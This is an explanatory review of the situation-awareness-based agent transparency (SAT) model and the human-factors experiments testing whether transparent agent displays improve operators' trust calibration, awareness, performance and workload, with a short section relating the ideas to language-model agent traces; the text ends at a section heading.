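# Situation-awareness-based transparency models and AI software agents

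## Why would an operator need to see inside an agent?

In human-factors research, which studies how people work with machines, agent transparency means how well an interface lets a person understand an automated agent's intent, reasoning, performance and future plans. An agent, in this literature, is a machine or program that pursues a goal with some independence, such as an unmanned aircraft that plans its own route, a robot that accompanies an infantry squad, or a program that recommends which vehicle to send on a mission. The operator supervises the agent or decides whether to accept its advice. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), written for the US Army Research Laboratory, proposed the best-known account of what an operator should see, the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model. Under this model, an interface should show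 what the agent is doing, why, and what outcome it predicts.

### The supervisor's problem

An agent that rarely fails is harder to oversee than one that fails often, because frequent failures keep the operator alert. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can make the human's job more difficult, since operators need more skill to understand the system while their own skills fade from lack of use. Forty years later, Endsley (2023) returned to this argument in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* and restated what she calls the automation conundrum: the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its operators are to be aware of critical information and able to take over when they must. She blames poor displays, lapses of vigilance, complacency, and the weaker mental engagement that comes from watching a task instead of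 doing it. She cites a count of 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand what the automation was doing.

Operators who check a reliable adviser less often are not necessarily lazy. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) point out in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* that some theorists regard this as adaptive, because checking takes time and seldom finds an error. If an adviser is right 65% of the time, about one check in three turns up an error. At 90% it is one in ten, and at 99% one in a hundred. An operator who stops checking at that point saves a great deal of effort and goes wrong only when the adviser does, but the operator is there to catch those errors.

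Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) tested part of this conundrum in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, using 204 students and a simulated air traffic control screen. Half the students had automation that found aircraft on course to pass too close to one another and moved one of them to a new altitude. The other half had automation that only highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths and left the students to decide whether to intervene. Both versions missed the same six of thirty conflicts, and students with the more automated version took longer to resolve them. Researchers call this pattern, in which more automation improves routine performance but makes failures worse, the lumberjack effect. Because both versions were 80% reliable, the experiment supports the conundrum's claim about the amount of automation but doesn't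 test its claim about reliability.

Not everyone accepts the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator and did not find the trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment was not a proper test. Students who have just learned a task may well respond to automation differently from professional reactor operators, so it is safer to treat the conundrum as a tendency than as a law.

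### Situation awareness

The inattentive supervisor lacks situation awareness. Endsley's 1988 definition, which the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) adopts, has three levels: perception of the elements in the environment, comprehension of their meaning, and projection of their status in the near future.

A driver on a motorway sees brake lights come on three cars ahead, which is perception. She understands that the traffic is bunching up and the gap in front of her is closing, which is comprehension. She expects to reach the back of the queue in a few seconds unless she slows down, which is projection. She can fail at any of these stages by missing the lights, seeing them but not realising that traffic is slowing, or realising it but misjudging how soon it will affect her.

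When the car steers and brakes for itself, the driver still needs to know about the queue ahead, but she also needs to know whether the car has detected it and will brake in time. If the car holds its speed, she needs to know whether the software has calculated that the gap is safe or the sensors have missed the queue. She can see the road through the windscreen, but she can see the state of the automation only if somebody has designed a display that shows it. The National Academies treat awareness of the AI system itself, including its status, the information it has and its projected performance, as critical to effective oversight.

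The concept of situation awareness has critics. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a 2026 review of 14 earlier systematic reviews, notes that researchers have never agreed on one operational definition. Some regard the term as only a label for various mental processes, and others locate awareness in the whole system of people and equipment instead of in one person's head. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a positive but only moderate association between awareness and task performance. That is about what one would expect, since a driver can understand the situation very well and still have no room to stop.

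AI researchers also use "situational awareness" in a different sense, to mean a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested.

### Calibrated trust, misuse and disuse

Operators who cannot check everything fall back on trust. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. This attitude is distinct from reliance, which is a behavior. Trust is calibrated when it matches the automation's capabilities. Overtrust exceeds those capabilities, and distrust falls short of them.

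Both mistakes have consequences outside the laboratory. Lee and See describe how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. They also describe paper mills where some operators rejected the automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 terms for these mistakes are misuse and disuse. For an operator who receives advice, misuse, or overreliance on automation, means accepting wrong advice, and disuse means rejecting correct advice.

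Chen and colleagues combine these terms in a table that crosses the automation's accuracy with the operator's response. The version below uses slightly plainer words.

| Agent's advice | Operator's response | Use of the agent | Trust | Signal-detection term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts it | Proper use | Calibrated trust | Hit |
| Right | Overrides it or changes it for the worse | Disuse | Distrust | Miss |
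| Wrong | Overrides it and puts it right | Proper disuse | Calibrated trust | Correct rejection |
| Wrong | Accepts it | Misuse | Overtrust | False alarm |
| Wrong | Overrides it and makes a different mistake | Error | Error | Error |

A false alarm here means that the operator accepted wrong advice. The bottom row matters in practice because an operator may recognise that a plan is bad without knowing a better one. The trust column needs some caution because it is based on a single act, and Lee and See took care to distinguish attitudes such as trust from acts. An operator short of time may accept advice without trusting it.

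Chen and colleagues do not expect transparency always to raise trust, since trust should fall when the interface shows that an agent is unreliable. Even when overall trust is well calibrated, an operator who knows that an adviser is right nine times in ten still cannot tell which recommendations are wrong. Lee and See use the term "specificity of trust" for how far a person's trust attaches to a particular component or function of the automation rather than to the whole machine. Gegoff and colleagues apply this idea to individual decisions. If operators can see the grounds for a recommendation, they can judge it on those grounds as well as on the adviser's record. This is perhaps the best reason for an operator to see inside an agent.

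The right-hand column of the table comes from signal detection theory, a method for analysing how people tell a signal from noise. The hit rate is the share of correct advice that the operator accepts, and the correct rejection rate is the share of wrong advice that the operator rejects. Neither rate means much alone, because an operator could get a perfect hit rate by accepting all advice or a perfect correct rejection rate by rejecting all of it.

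Sensitivity and response bias distinguish discernment from these habits. Sensitivity is how well the operator tells right advice from wrong, and response bias is how far the operator leans towards agreeing whatever the advice. A display that gives people better grounds for judgement should increase sensitivity, so that they accept more of the good advice, reject more of the bad, or both. One that merely makes the agent look competent shifts the bias, which raises the hit rate but lowers the correct rejection rate. An experimenter who reports only how often people accepted good advice cannot tell the two displays apart.

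Definitions also vary between experiments. In Gegoff and colleagues' experiment, participants scored a hit only if they accepted the right plan and correctly judged whether the information behind it was accurate. This standard is stricter than the one in the Army table and excludes people who were right by luck.

### How researchers measure awareness and workload

The usual objective measure of awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter freezes a simulation at moments the participant cannot predict and asks questions that have right answers. On the motorway, these might be which vehicles are braking, whether the gap is closing, and whether the car will have to stop. The experimenter compares the answers with those of experts who have full knowledge of the situation. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), participants rate their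 own awareness on a scale after finishing the task. This is easy to run and doesn't interrupt the task.

SAGAT, an objective test of situation awareness, and SART, a self-rating, can give different results for the same display. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments on transparency. In one, awareness improved with transparency according to SAGAT but not SART, probably because people do not know what they have missed. The driver who overlooked the brake lights has no reason to rate her awareness lower. Across 37 studies, Endsley found that objective and subjective measures of awareness correlated very poorly. She also cites a survey of Tesla drivers in which 46% believed that Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% reported increased complacency and 15% reported mind-wandering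 and fatigued driving.

Self-ratings seem mainly to measure confidence. According to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, they also vary with workload and with how well the task turned out, so people who succeed tend to think they understood. Self-ratings still have some use, because confidence determines whether an operator checks again, and an operator with poor awareness is better off knowing it. But a rise in SART scores is weak evidence that anyone understood the agent better.

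SAGAT has the strongest support of any available measure. It detected the predicted difference in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that used it as intended. This evidence comes entirely from reviews by Endsley, who devised the technique, although the reviews cover more than 200 studies by many researchers. Counting these results as successes also assumes that the predictions were correct. Critics add that the questions may prompt participants to remember or notice things, and the quality of the result depends on how well the experimenter chose the questions. Interruptions do not appear to harm performance or add to workload, but it is unclear whether they alter awareness.

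Workload is the mental effort that a task demands, and each extra item on a display can add to it by giving the operator more to read. The standard questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), on which participants rate a task for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort and other factors. The overall score can be misleading. In one experiment in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues, a more transparent display increased the score, mainly because participants rated physical demand higher. The experimenters supposed that participants had counted the additional reading as physical work. Some researchers instead give people a second task to do at the same time, expecting performance on it to drop if the main task takes up more of their attention.

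Eye tracking does not rely on operators' assessments of themselves. Researchers have used it to measure both workload and awareness, but it can be hard to tell which one a reading reflects. An operator may look at a panel for a long time because it is difficult, because it has more to read, or because she is using it well. Pupils respond to light and emotion as well as to effort. For awareness, eye tracking captures only perception. It can show that a driver looked at the brake lights, but not how she interpreted them.

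### Seeing into an agent and seeing through it

Engineers use "transparency" in two nearly opposite senses, which van de Merwe and colleagues call "seeing through" and "seeing into". Someone who steers a robot from a distance wants to see through it. The design succeeds when short delays, good feedback and an immersive display let the operator handle distant objects without noticing the machine. To let an operator see into an agent, the interface deliberately draws attention to the machine. It shows what the agent is doing, why, and what it will do next, so that the operator can judge when to leave it alone and when to step in.

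A program that takes an instruction and returns a finished result, showing nothing in between, is about as transparent as software can be, if transparency means staying out of sight. But its operator can't see how it produced the result, and must either trust the result or redo the work to check it.

In the SAT model, agent transparency means that the operator can see into the agent. This addresses the conundrum by making the agent's recommendations easier to check. If the grounds for a recommendation are already on the screen, an operator may look at them even when the agent is nearly always right. The National Academies (2022) conclude that real-time transparency compensates significantly for the poor performance of people who are out of the loop because of automation. But operators still have to read the additional information, and a complacent operator can ignore even a good display.

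### Language-model agents and their traces

A language-model agent is software in which a large language model, a program trained to continue text, plans and takes actions through tools such as a browser or a terminal. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair code that fails a test. The model receives the request and a description of the available tools, then writes a command, perhaps to run the test. The surrounding software runs the command and adds the result to the text the model receives next. The model then writes another command, to open a file or change a line, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer or somebody stops it. A long task can take hundreds of these steps.

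The trace is the record that the agent shows of its plan, reasoning, actions and results. For the repair, it might contain a list of intended steps, a few sentences on why one function looks faulty, the commands, and the test output before and after the change. The surrounding software can log commands and results as they occur, but the model writes the plan and the reasons the same way it writes any other text. The programmer who reads the trace before deciding whether to accept the repair is in the position that the Army table describes. She can accept or reject the repair, which may be right or wrong, and unless she redoes the work herself, the trace may be all she has to judge it by.

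## What do the three levels of the SAT model contain?

The SAT model lists the information an interface should give an operator who must accept or reject an agent's work. Chen and colleagues developed it with military robots and planning software in mind. They define agent transparency as "the descriptive quality of an interface" that helps an operator understand the agent.

This definition makes transparency a property of the interface, so a simple agent with an uninformative screen can be less transparent than a very complicated agent whose screen clearly shows the reasons for its choices. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, instead treats transparency as the operator's awareness of what the agent is doing and intends. But if transparency is awareness, more transparency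 improves awareness by definition, and an experiment can't test whether it does. The 2014 definition leaves open whether an operator learns anything from a transparent display.

### What, why and what next

Level 1 covers what the agent is doing, including its current state, goals and intentions, proposed actions and progress so far.

Level 2 covers the reasoning behind the agent's plan, including the constraints and affordances the agent considered. An affordance is a feature of the surroundings that makes an action easier, such as open ground that gives a robot's camera a clear view. Level 2 also includes risk, feasibility and the trade-offs between alternatives.

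Level 3 covers the agent's predictions, including the consequences of its actions, the likelihood of success or failure, and the uncertainty in those predictions. It also covers the agent's limitations, such as how likely it is to make an error in the current conditions.

In an example adapted from Chen and colleagues, a planning agent proposes to send one vehicle to a target when another is closer. Level 1 information shows the chosen vehicle and its route. The operator may well think the choice is a mistake until Level 2 information shows that the closer vehicle lacks the right equipment. At Level 3, the display might also show that the chosen vehicle should arrive in eight minutes, unless the road is worse than the agent assumes.

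Forecasts are hard to display well because people misread probabilities. A rise in the probability of success from 0.95 to 0.99 looks small, but it raises the odds from 19:1 to 99:1. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest using ranges and graphics instead of bare numbers. They also recommend that military displays show the chance of success rather than the chance of failure, because people tend to gamble to avoid a loss. But if wording changes which plan an operator prefers, any wording the designer picks will have some influence on the decision.

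### Where the levels come from

The model combines three earlier accounts, one of how people understand a situation, one of how software agents choose what to do, and one of what people base their trust on.

The SAT model's levels follow the order of the levels in Endsley's theory of situation awareness. Level 1 information helps the operator perceive what the agent is doing, Level 2 helps with comprehension, and Level 3 helps with projection. The SAT levels classify the information shown on a screen, whereas Endsley's describe what a person knows. An operator can therefore read a Level 3 forecast without understanding it. She can also look at a route on a map, which is Level 1 information, and work out for herself that the vehicle will run out of fuel.

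In 1995, the computer scientists Rao and Georgeff set out the beliefs-desires-intentions framework, which describes how a rational agent works. The agent's beliefs are its information about the world, its desires are the goals it might pursue, and its intentions are the goals it has committed to. Bhaskara explains that the agent updates its beliefs from sensors, messages and inference, then selects a goal and carries out a plan. Designers can use the framework to identify what an agent can report about its internal state.

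The SAT model takes purpose, process and performance from Lee and See, who identified them as the bases of trust in automation. Purpose is the reason designers built the machine, process is how it works and whether its methods suit the task, and performance is how reliable and capable it is. The operator of an unmanned vehicle, for example, might need to know that its purpose is to detect threats along a route, that its algorithm identifies threats only within a certain distance, and that it performs poorly in some kinds of terrain. In 2012, Lee proposed that interfaces should show all three, with their history, in a form simple enough not to overwhelm users.

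*Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) labels the contents of each level with terms from these sources. The table below follows those labels.

| Level | Main contents | Awareness it supports | Beliefs, desires, intentions | Purpose, process, performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | State, goals, proposed actions, progress | Perception | Desires and intentions | Purpose, process and current performance |
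| 2 | Reasoning, constraints and affordances | Comprehension | Beliefs | Purpose |
| 3 | Predicted outcomes, limitations, uncertainty | Projection | None | History of performance |

The last column fits the three levels only loosely, since purpose appears twice and most of Lee and See's scheme falls into Level 1. The terms have also changed meaning. Lee and See use "purpose" for what the designers intended, while Chen and colleagues use it at Level 1 for the agent's current goal, which may change from minute to minute.

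### Levels that need not build on one another

In Endsley's theory, each level of awareness builds on the one before, because a person who has not noticed something can hardly understand it. The order is not strict, though, since what people already understand also directs what they look for, as Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)*. Chen and colleagues do not think transparency has to build up in this way. An operator short of time may need only the proposed action (Level 1) and its projected outcome (Level 3).

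If an agent proposes a route and puts the chance of success at 90%, an operator who skips the agent's reasons can decide whether 90% is good enough, but she can't tell whether the agent knew about a bridge that collapsed that morning. This may not matter much if she knows nothing the agent doesn't, and in an emergency she may not have time to use what she knows anyway.

Most experiments have nevertheless added the levels cumulatively. One experiment on the planning agent described below compared Level 1 alone, Levels 1 and 2, and all three levels. Another started with Levels 1 and 2, then added projections, then uncertainty. The main study of the squad robot used four displays, ranging from Level 1 alone to all three levels plus uncertainty.

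This arrangement suits a designer deciding how much to put on a screen, but it makes the model hard to test. If operators do better when forecasts appear, the forecasts may have helped on their own or only in combination with the reasons already shown. None of these experiments tested a display with only Levels 1 and 3, so they cannot show whether the hurried operator would manage without the reasons.

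### The Autonomous Squad Member

Chen and colleagues worked out the levels for two projects that the US Department of Defense was funding. The Autonomous Squad Member is a small ground robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad on foot. It weighs competing motives, such as completing the mission and preserving its ability to pursue later goals. It then chooses an action, such as moving forward, going around an obstacle or seeking cover, and predicts how much of its resources the action will use.

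At Level 1 of the 2014 design, the display lists the tasks the robot has divided its orders into and shows its progress on them. A soldier can therefore see whether the robot has misinterpreted his orders before it sets off in the wrong direction. If the list matches what he meant, he only has to monitor it.

Level 2 consists of icons for needs, hazards and affordances, laid over a satellite view of the possible routes. A blue icon with a cell tower means the robot needs more information about signal strength. A hazard icon might mean that rough ground could make the robot overheat, and a green eye means nothing restricts its line of sight.

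For Level 3, the robot estimates what will happen in the rest of the mission based on what has happened so far, including how fast it has used its resources. The designers planned to show these estimates with small triangles for rising and falling quantities, coloured according to the overall state of the system.

The version used in the main experiment was simpler because a squad that may come under fire has little time to study a screen. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) describes an "at a glance" panel with icons for the robot's plan, its main motive and its predicted outcome. Red blocks beside the outcome icon show how much of a resource the robot expects to use, from one block for a little to three for a severe loss. One solid block next to a faint one means the robot is certain to use a little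 and may use more. The 2014 report listed the opposite convention, in which greater opacity means greater uncertainty, so a soldier who moved from one display to another could easily misread the second.

A single icon for the robot's motive explains little of its reasoning. If the icon shows that the robot is trying to save time, the soldier still does not know what else the robot considered or how much weight it gave to each goal. Cha and colleagues themselves raise this objection to the panel. A later version added a second row of icons for the underlying logic, which could show, for instance, that the robot had detected loud noises or the squad lying down. A soldier could use that information to correct the robot, since he knows whether his squad is under attack or resting.

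### The IMPACT planner

In the second project, the Intelligent Multi-UxV Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (IMPACT), one person supervises several unmanned vehicles in the air, on the ground and at sea. The operator "calls a play" by choosing a template for a common manoeuvre, which the software then turns into a detailed plan. The software can also suggest a play. Either way, several interconnected programs produce the plan, and the operator has to decide whether to use it.

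Level 1 information in the 2014 design includes the goal of the play, the route, and each vehicle's role and health. It also includes maps, weather reports and threat conditions, so the operator can check the facts behind the plan against the known state of the world.

At Level 2 the display relates the vehicles' capabilities and resources to the plan. For example, it shows fuel as a grid of blocks, an approach Chen and colleagues took from other designers. The whole grid stands for a full tank, with a different colour for the fuel that each planned task will use. A red line marks the point where the vehicle must refuel. When the agent proposes an extra task, new blocks appear in the grid, and any that fall below the line turn red. The operator sees at once why the agent has passed over a vehicle that seems to have plenty of fuel.

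Level 3 shows how long the plan will take, how likely it is to succeed and the limitations of the agent's information. Each vehicle has its own line on a timeline. A colour code shows how reliable each factor behind the plan is, so an old weather report, for example, stands out as a weak point. Wide margins around a projected path mean the vehicle may not follow it exactly.

Researchers simplified this design too, because the participants in the experiments were university students. Cha and colleagues describe the second version, in which the agent recommends Plan A and offers Plan B as an alternative. Each plan has its own map, on which faster vehicles appear larger (Level 2), a small icon shows how long each vehicle will take to reach its goal (Level 3), and vehicles whose capabilities or timing are uncertain appear faint.

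Four vertical scales beside the maps show time, coverage, fuel endurance and general capability. Each plan has a circle on each scale, and a higher circle means the plan does better. The scales run from most important on the left to least important on the right, and a wider scale means the agent gave that factor more weight. A hollow circle marks an uncertain estimate. Text below the graphics explains the agent's reasoning, its forecasts and any assumptions it made where it lacked information.

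The operator can question much more in this display than in the squad robot's icons. For example, she might accept every estimate but reject the plan because the agent prioritized speed, while the commander cares more about coverage.

### What the designers expected

Chen and colleagues predicted that transparency would improve performance by calibrating trust. They expected trust to be low for an unreliable agent, moderate for a fairly reliable one and high only for a perfectly reliable one, so a display that reveals an agent's faults should lower trust in it.

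The researchers did not keep to this prediction. A year later, in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) hypothesised that more transparency would raise operators' trust in the robot. That follows from the model only if people start out trusting the robot less than its reliability warrants. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues went further, writing that transparency can increase trust even in less reliable systems, because an agent that reveals its uncertainty shows that it can detect its own limits.

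These statements are compatible if they concern trust in different things. An operator may come to trust an agent's warnings about itself but trust its advice less. A higher score on a questionnaire about trust in "the system" would not show which kind of trust had changed.

Chen and colleagues predicted that a fuller display would raise the operator's workload. They thought Level 3 could offset part of the increase, because the agent calculates the chances of success so the operator doesn't have to. They also hoped that well-integrated graphics would help, and they asked other researchers to measure the effect. Boyce and colleagues also predicted a rise, but most of the early experiments did not find one.

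### Information in both directions

In the 2014 model, information flows from the agent to the operator. The operator can intervene, but the levels do not cover what she tells the agent or what the agent knows about her. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues revised the model in 2018 to cover both, reasoning that newer agents could learn from people and share tasks with them.

The Dynamic SAT model keeps the three levels but treats them as connected parts of the agent's decision-making. In one example, an autonomous vehicle has to visit a tree and a sign. When it chooses to go to the tree first, it starts to reason about the ground between itself and the tree, and its forecast now includes reaching the tree but not the sign. If it meets an obstruction, the forecast changes.

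Experience can also change the earlier levels. On its way to the sign, the vehicle uses what it has learned to avoid the obstruction, but it gets stuck in a mud puddle. Its forecast no longer matches its state, so it replaces its old goal with getting out of the mud. The same paper calls the levels independent, probably because a designer can display any level without the others. Inside the agent, however, a change in one level will usually change the rest, so a screen that updates the plan but keeps the old forecast would be misleading.

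The human partner can change the plan, question the reasoning or correct a forecast at any point. Suppose the agent reports that it has planned around three constraints, and the operator knows from an intelligence report that one of them no longer matters. She can tell the agent to ignore it. Without this Level 2 information, she might never realise that the plan was worse than it needed to be.

The agent also needs information about the operator's goals and reasons, and it should show what it has understood. The squad robot's display already did a little of this by showing what the robot took its human teammates to be doing. Most of the rest was still a proposal in 2018, including controls that would let a soldier change a constraint's priority. Gao and colleagues object that the dynamic model does not make clear that transparency works by giving the partners a shared mental model. They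 also note that a successful team needs more than transparency.

The idea that a robot should report on its human partner is older than the SAT model. Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, divided the subject into what a robot conveys about itself and its world and what it conveys about the human. The robot-to-human part has four components:

- The intentional model covers why designers built the robot and the general principles on which it deals with people, including whether it might ever override an order.
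- The task model covers its current goals, progress, capabilities and errors.
- The analytical model covers how it reaches decisions.
- The environment model covers what it understands about terrain, weather, hostile forces and limits on time.

Lyons gives the example of a search-and-rescue robot that hovers in one place for a long time. An operator who knows that it is checking a victim for signs of life will leave it alone, but one who thinks it should be returning to base will suspect a fault. From the analytical model, an operator can learn that the robot combines satellite images with ground-sensor data, so she can take over the navigation when she learns that somebody has tampered with the sensors.

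The robot-of-human part consists of a teamwork model and a human state model. In the teamwork model, the robot shows which tasks it believes are its own, which belong to the human, and how much autonomy it currently has. In the human state model, it shows what it has detected about the person's workload, emotions or fatigue, and it might offer to take on more work when she seems overloaded. The robot could easily be wrong about her, which is a good reason for it to show her its assessment before acting.

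Lyons also gives training a larger role than the SAT model does. Operators can learn a robot's purpose and its general way of reasoning before a mission, so the screen doesn't have to repeat them.

Some researchers describe the same concerns as observability, predictability and directability, meaning that the operator can see what an agent is doing, anticipate what it will do next and redirect it. *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy*, a short review, treats transparency as observability and predictability, which correspond roughly to Levels 1 and 3. No level covers directability, since a display can explain an agent perfectly without giving the operator a way to redirect it. Chen and colleagues said in 2014 that an interface should support directability, but only the dynamic version of the SAT model includes it.

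### Where one level ends and the next begins

Real information is often hard to assign to a single level. A plan, for example, exists now but concerns the future. Chen and colleagues put proposed actions and routes at Level 1, so a plan counts as present intent, and the result the agent expects from it belongs to Level 3. A route drawn on a map is therefore Level 1, and the arrival time is Level 3. This rule is harder to apply when a plan includes a forecast. "Take the north road, which will be clear by noon" combines an action with a prediction, and the prediction is the reason for the action.

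Level 2 reasons and Level 3 forecasts can also be very similar. According to Bhaskara, operators in the IMPACT experiment read at Level 2 that an aircraft called Hawk was the fastest available, and at Level 3 that Hawk should arrive the quickest. The forecast adds some information, since a fast aircraft might have further to fly. But many operators would have inferred it themselves, so adding such a sentence is a weak test of whether forecasts help.

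Uncertainty about present facts is even harder to place in the model. The model puts uncertainty at Level 3 because forecasts depend on things that nobody knows exactly. But a robot may also be unsure whether there is an enemy in the wood now, which is not a forecast. The 2014 design for the squad robot puts information that the robot lacks at Level 2, under needs. In the later experiment, faint areas around icons showed that the robot was unsure of a hazard's present location, and these belonged to a separate condition called U, for uncertainty. The separate condition allowed the researchers to test uncertainty apart from projection, but it also suggests that uncertainty was never really part of Level 3, since an agent can be unsure of its facts, its reasoning or its forecasts.

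Chen and colleagues list the history of past performance at both Level 2 and Level 3, perhaps deliberately. The history can explain why a robot chose a route it got through last time, and it can also support a forecast if the robot has failed on half of such routes. Similarly, the amount of fuel in the tank is a Level 1 fact, but it becomes a Level 2 constraint if it rules out a plan. It seems best to sort information by how the operator uses it and accept that some facts will appear twice, although readers then can't tell from a level's number what was on the screen.

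Experiments on transparency are hard to compare when they provide different information at each step. Bhaskara reviewed five and found that the amount of information at each step varied, partly because only some of the studies used the SAT model. All five gave basic information at the lowest step and added the agent's reasoning at the next. Above that, depending on the study, "high transparency" meant predicted outcomes, uncertainty about a recommendation, or the time at which the agent had received a report, which is additional reasoning rather than a forecast.

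Researchers have assigned similar information to different levels, even for the same robot. Boyce and colleagues showed one group of participants the squad robot's current status at Level 1. For the next group, they added the hazardous and helpful areas on the map, which they counted as the robot's reasoning at Level 2. In the later experiment that Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe, Level 1 already included the robot's view of its surroundings, and Level 2 added an icon for its main motive. Both experiments compared Level 1 with Levels 1 and 2 combined, but the first tested whether a map of hazards helps, and the second tested whether knowing the robot's motive helps.

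## Do transparent agents improve awareness and performance, and at what cost in workload?

Transparent displays usually help people decide whether to accept an agent's proposal, and they often help people who supervise an agent and can take over from it. The evidence of a benefit is much weaker for people who can only watch. Most experiments found no rise in workload, but that finding is less certain than it appears.

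The fullest review comes from van de Merwe and colleagues, who screened 1,575 papers published between 2000 and January 2021 and kept 17, all from 2014 or later. Each reported an experiment that compared more and less transparent versions of an agent in safety-critical work and measured awareness, workload or performance. Nine had military settings, and eight used the SAT model to decide what to display. The statistics were reported too inconsistently to pool, so the reviewers recorded whether each measure rose, fell or stayed the same.

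| Operator's job | Studies | Awareness | Performance | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging proposals | 6 | Measured in one study, with mixed results | More accurate decisions in three studies, mixed effects on speed | No change |
| Supervising, with power to intervene | 5 | Better or unchanged | Mostly better, but worse in one nuclear experiment | Mostly lower, higher in one study |
| Monitoring only | 6 | Better in one study, otherwise unchanged | Hardly measured | Higher in one study, lower in one, otherwise unchanged |

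Only five of the 17 studies measured awareness, workload and performance together. The SAT model implies that a display improves performance by improving awareness. Performance gains were clearest for people who judge proposals, but only one study of that job measured awareness. That study, on missions that combined a crewed helicopter with unmanned aircraft, is the one in which SAGAT and SART gave conflicting results. Better awareness may well explain the performance gains, but these experiments barely test that explanation.

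### Judging an agent's proposals

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) describes the first base-defence experiment with the IMPACT planner. University students chose between the agent's recommendation, Plan A, and its alternative, Plan B. Each student completed eight missions at each of three transparency levels.

Plan A was wrong in three of every eight missions because the agent had not accounted for outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. Before each mission, the students received this information in a set of four messages, two of which mattered to the decision. To reject a bad plan, a student had to notice that something in the messages undermined it.

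Bhaskara gives the rates at which students accepted good plans and rejected bad ones. The last column below combines these rates into the number of right decisions an average student would make in eight missions.

| Information displayed | Right plans accepted | Wrong plans rejected | Right decisions out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic plan | 76% | 55% | 5.5 |
| Plan and reasoning | 87% | 67% | 6.4 |
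| Plan, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 6.9 |

Students with the basic display did only slightly better than if they had accepted every recommendation, which would have given them five right decisions out of eight. When the agent was wrong, they rejected its plan 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected from choosing between two plans at random.

Seeing the agent's reasoning helped students accept good plans and reject bad ones more often. A student who saw why the agent preferred Plan A could check those reasons against her messages. Statements of uncertainty made no significant difference to how often students accepted good plans, but helped them reject bad ones. One such statement was that the effect of fog on a vehicle's speed was unknown. This showed the student where the plan was weak, and perhaps prompted her to look at the messages again.

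The students did not take longer to decide with the fuller displays. Bhaskara notes that the supporting information was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. Operators outside the laboratory may not have that advantage. The experiment shows that people can use accurate information to catch a bad plan, but it didn't test what they would do with false information.

*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) repeated the base-defence task with the redesigned display of maps and sliding scales. Participants again performed better with more transparency and did not report a significant increase in workload, but this time they took longer to decide. Descriptions of the experiment differ over what was on the screen. The summary by Stowers and colleagues lists a basic display, one with reasoning, and one with reasoning and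 uncertainty. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, even the plainest display included reasoning, and the other two added forecasts and then uncertainty. In both accounts, fuller displays led to better decisions, but the discrepancy makes it hard to say how much the forecasts contributed.

Experiments at the University of Western Australia, including work reported in *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, have found similar gains in accuracy when people choose between vehicles. In an air traffic control experiment that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, participants allowed fewer aircraft to come too close together when the automation's advice was more transparent.

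In one study from the review, airline pilots acting as ground operators checked an automated planner's suggestions for alternative landing sites, and they checked them less when the planner was more transparent. This saved time if the display already contained what they needed, but if a plausible explanation only reassured them, they would miss errors they might otherwise have caught.

More information does not always improve decisions. In two experiments that Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe, an agent called RoboLeader recommended changes to a convoy's route. One group saw only the recommendation, another also saw a reason such as dense fog ahead, and a third saw the reason and how long ago the agent had received the report. In the first experiment, participants knew the conditions on their original route but not on the alternative. Those who saw the reason accepted fewer wrong recommendations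 than those who saw only the recommendation, and they reported no extra workload. Adding the age of the report removed most of the benefit, probably because participants did not know how to interpret it, since fog reported an hour earlier might or might not have cleared.

In the second RoboLeader experiment, participants had information about both routes. The agent's reasons no longer produced a clear benefit, and they seemed to harm the performance of people who described themselves as prone to complacency. Reasons are most useful when they tell the operator something she can't already see, and these participants could compare the routes themselves.

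Forecasts can also fail to help. Bhaskara describes an experiment in which participants planned routes for a squad accompanied by a robot. They used less fuel when they could see the reasoning behind the options than when they had only basic information. But they used more fuel when they also saw a graph projecting each route's effect on the whole mission than when they saw the reasoning alone. Overall, displays for judging proposals therefore have a good record, and showing the agent's reasoning has helped more consistently than showing its forecasts.

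### Supervising an agent that is already at work

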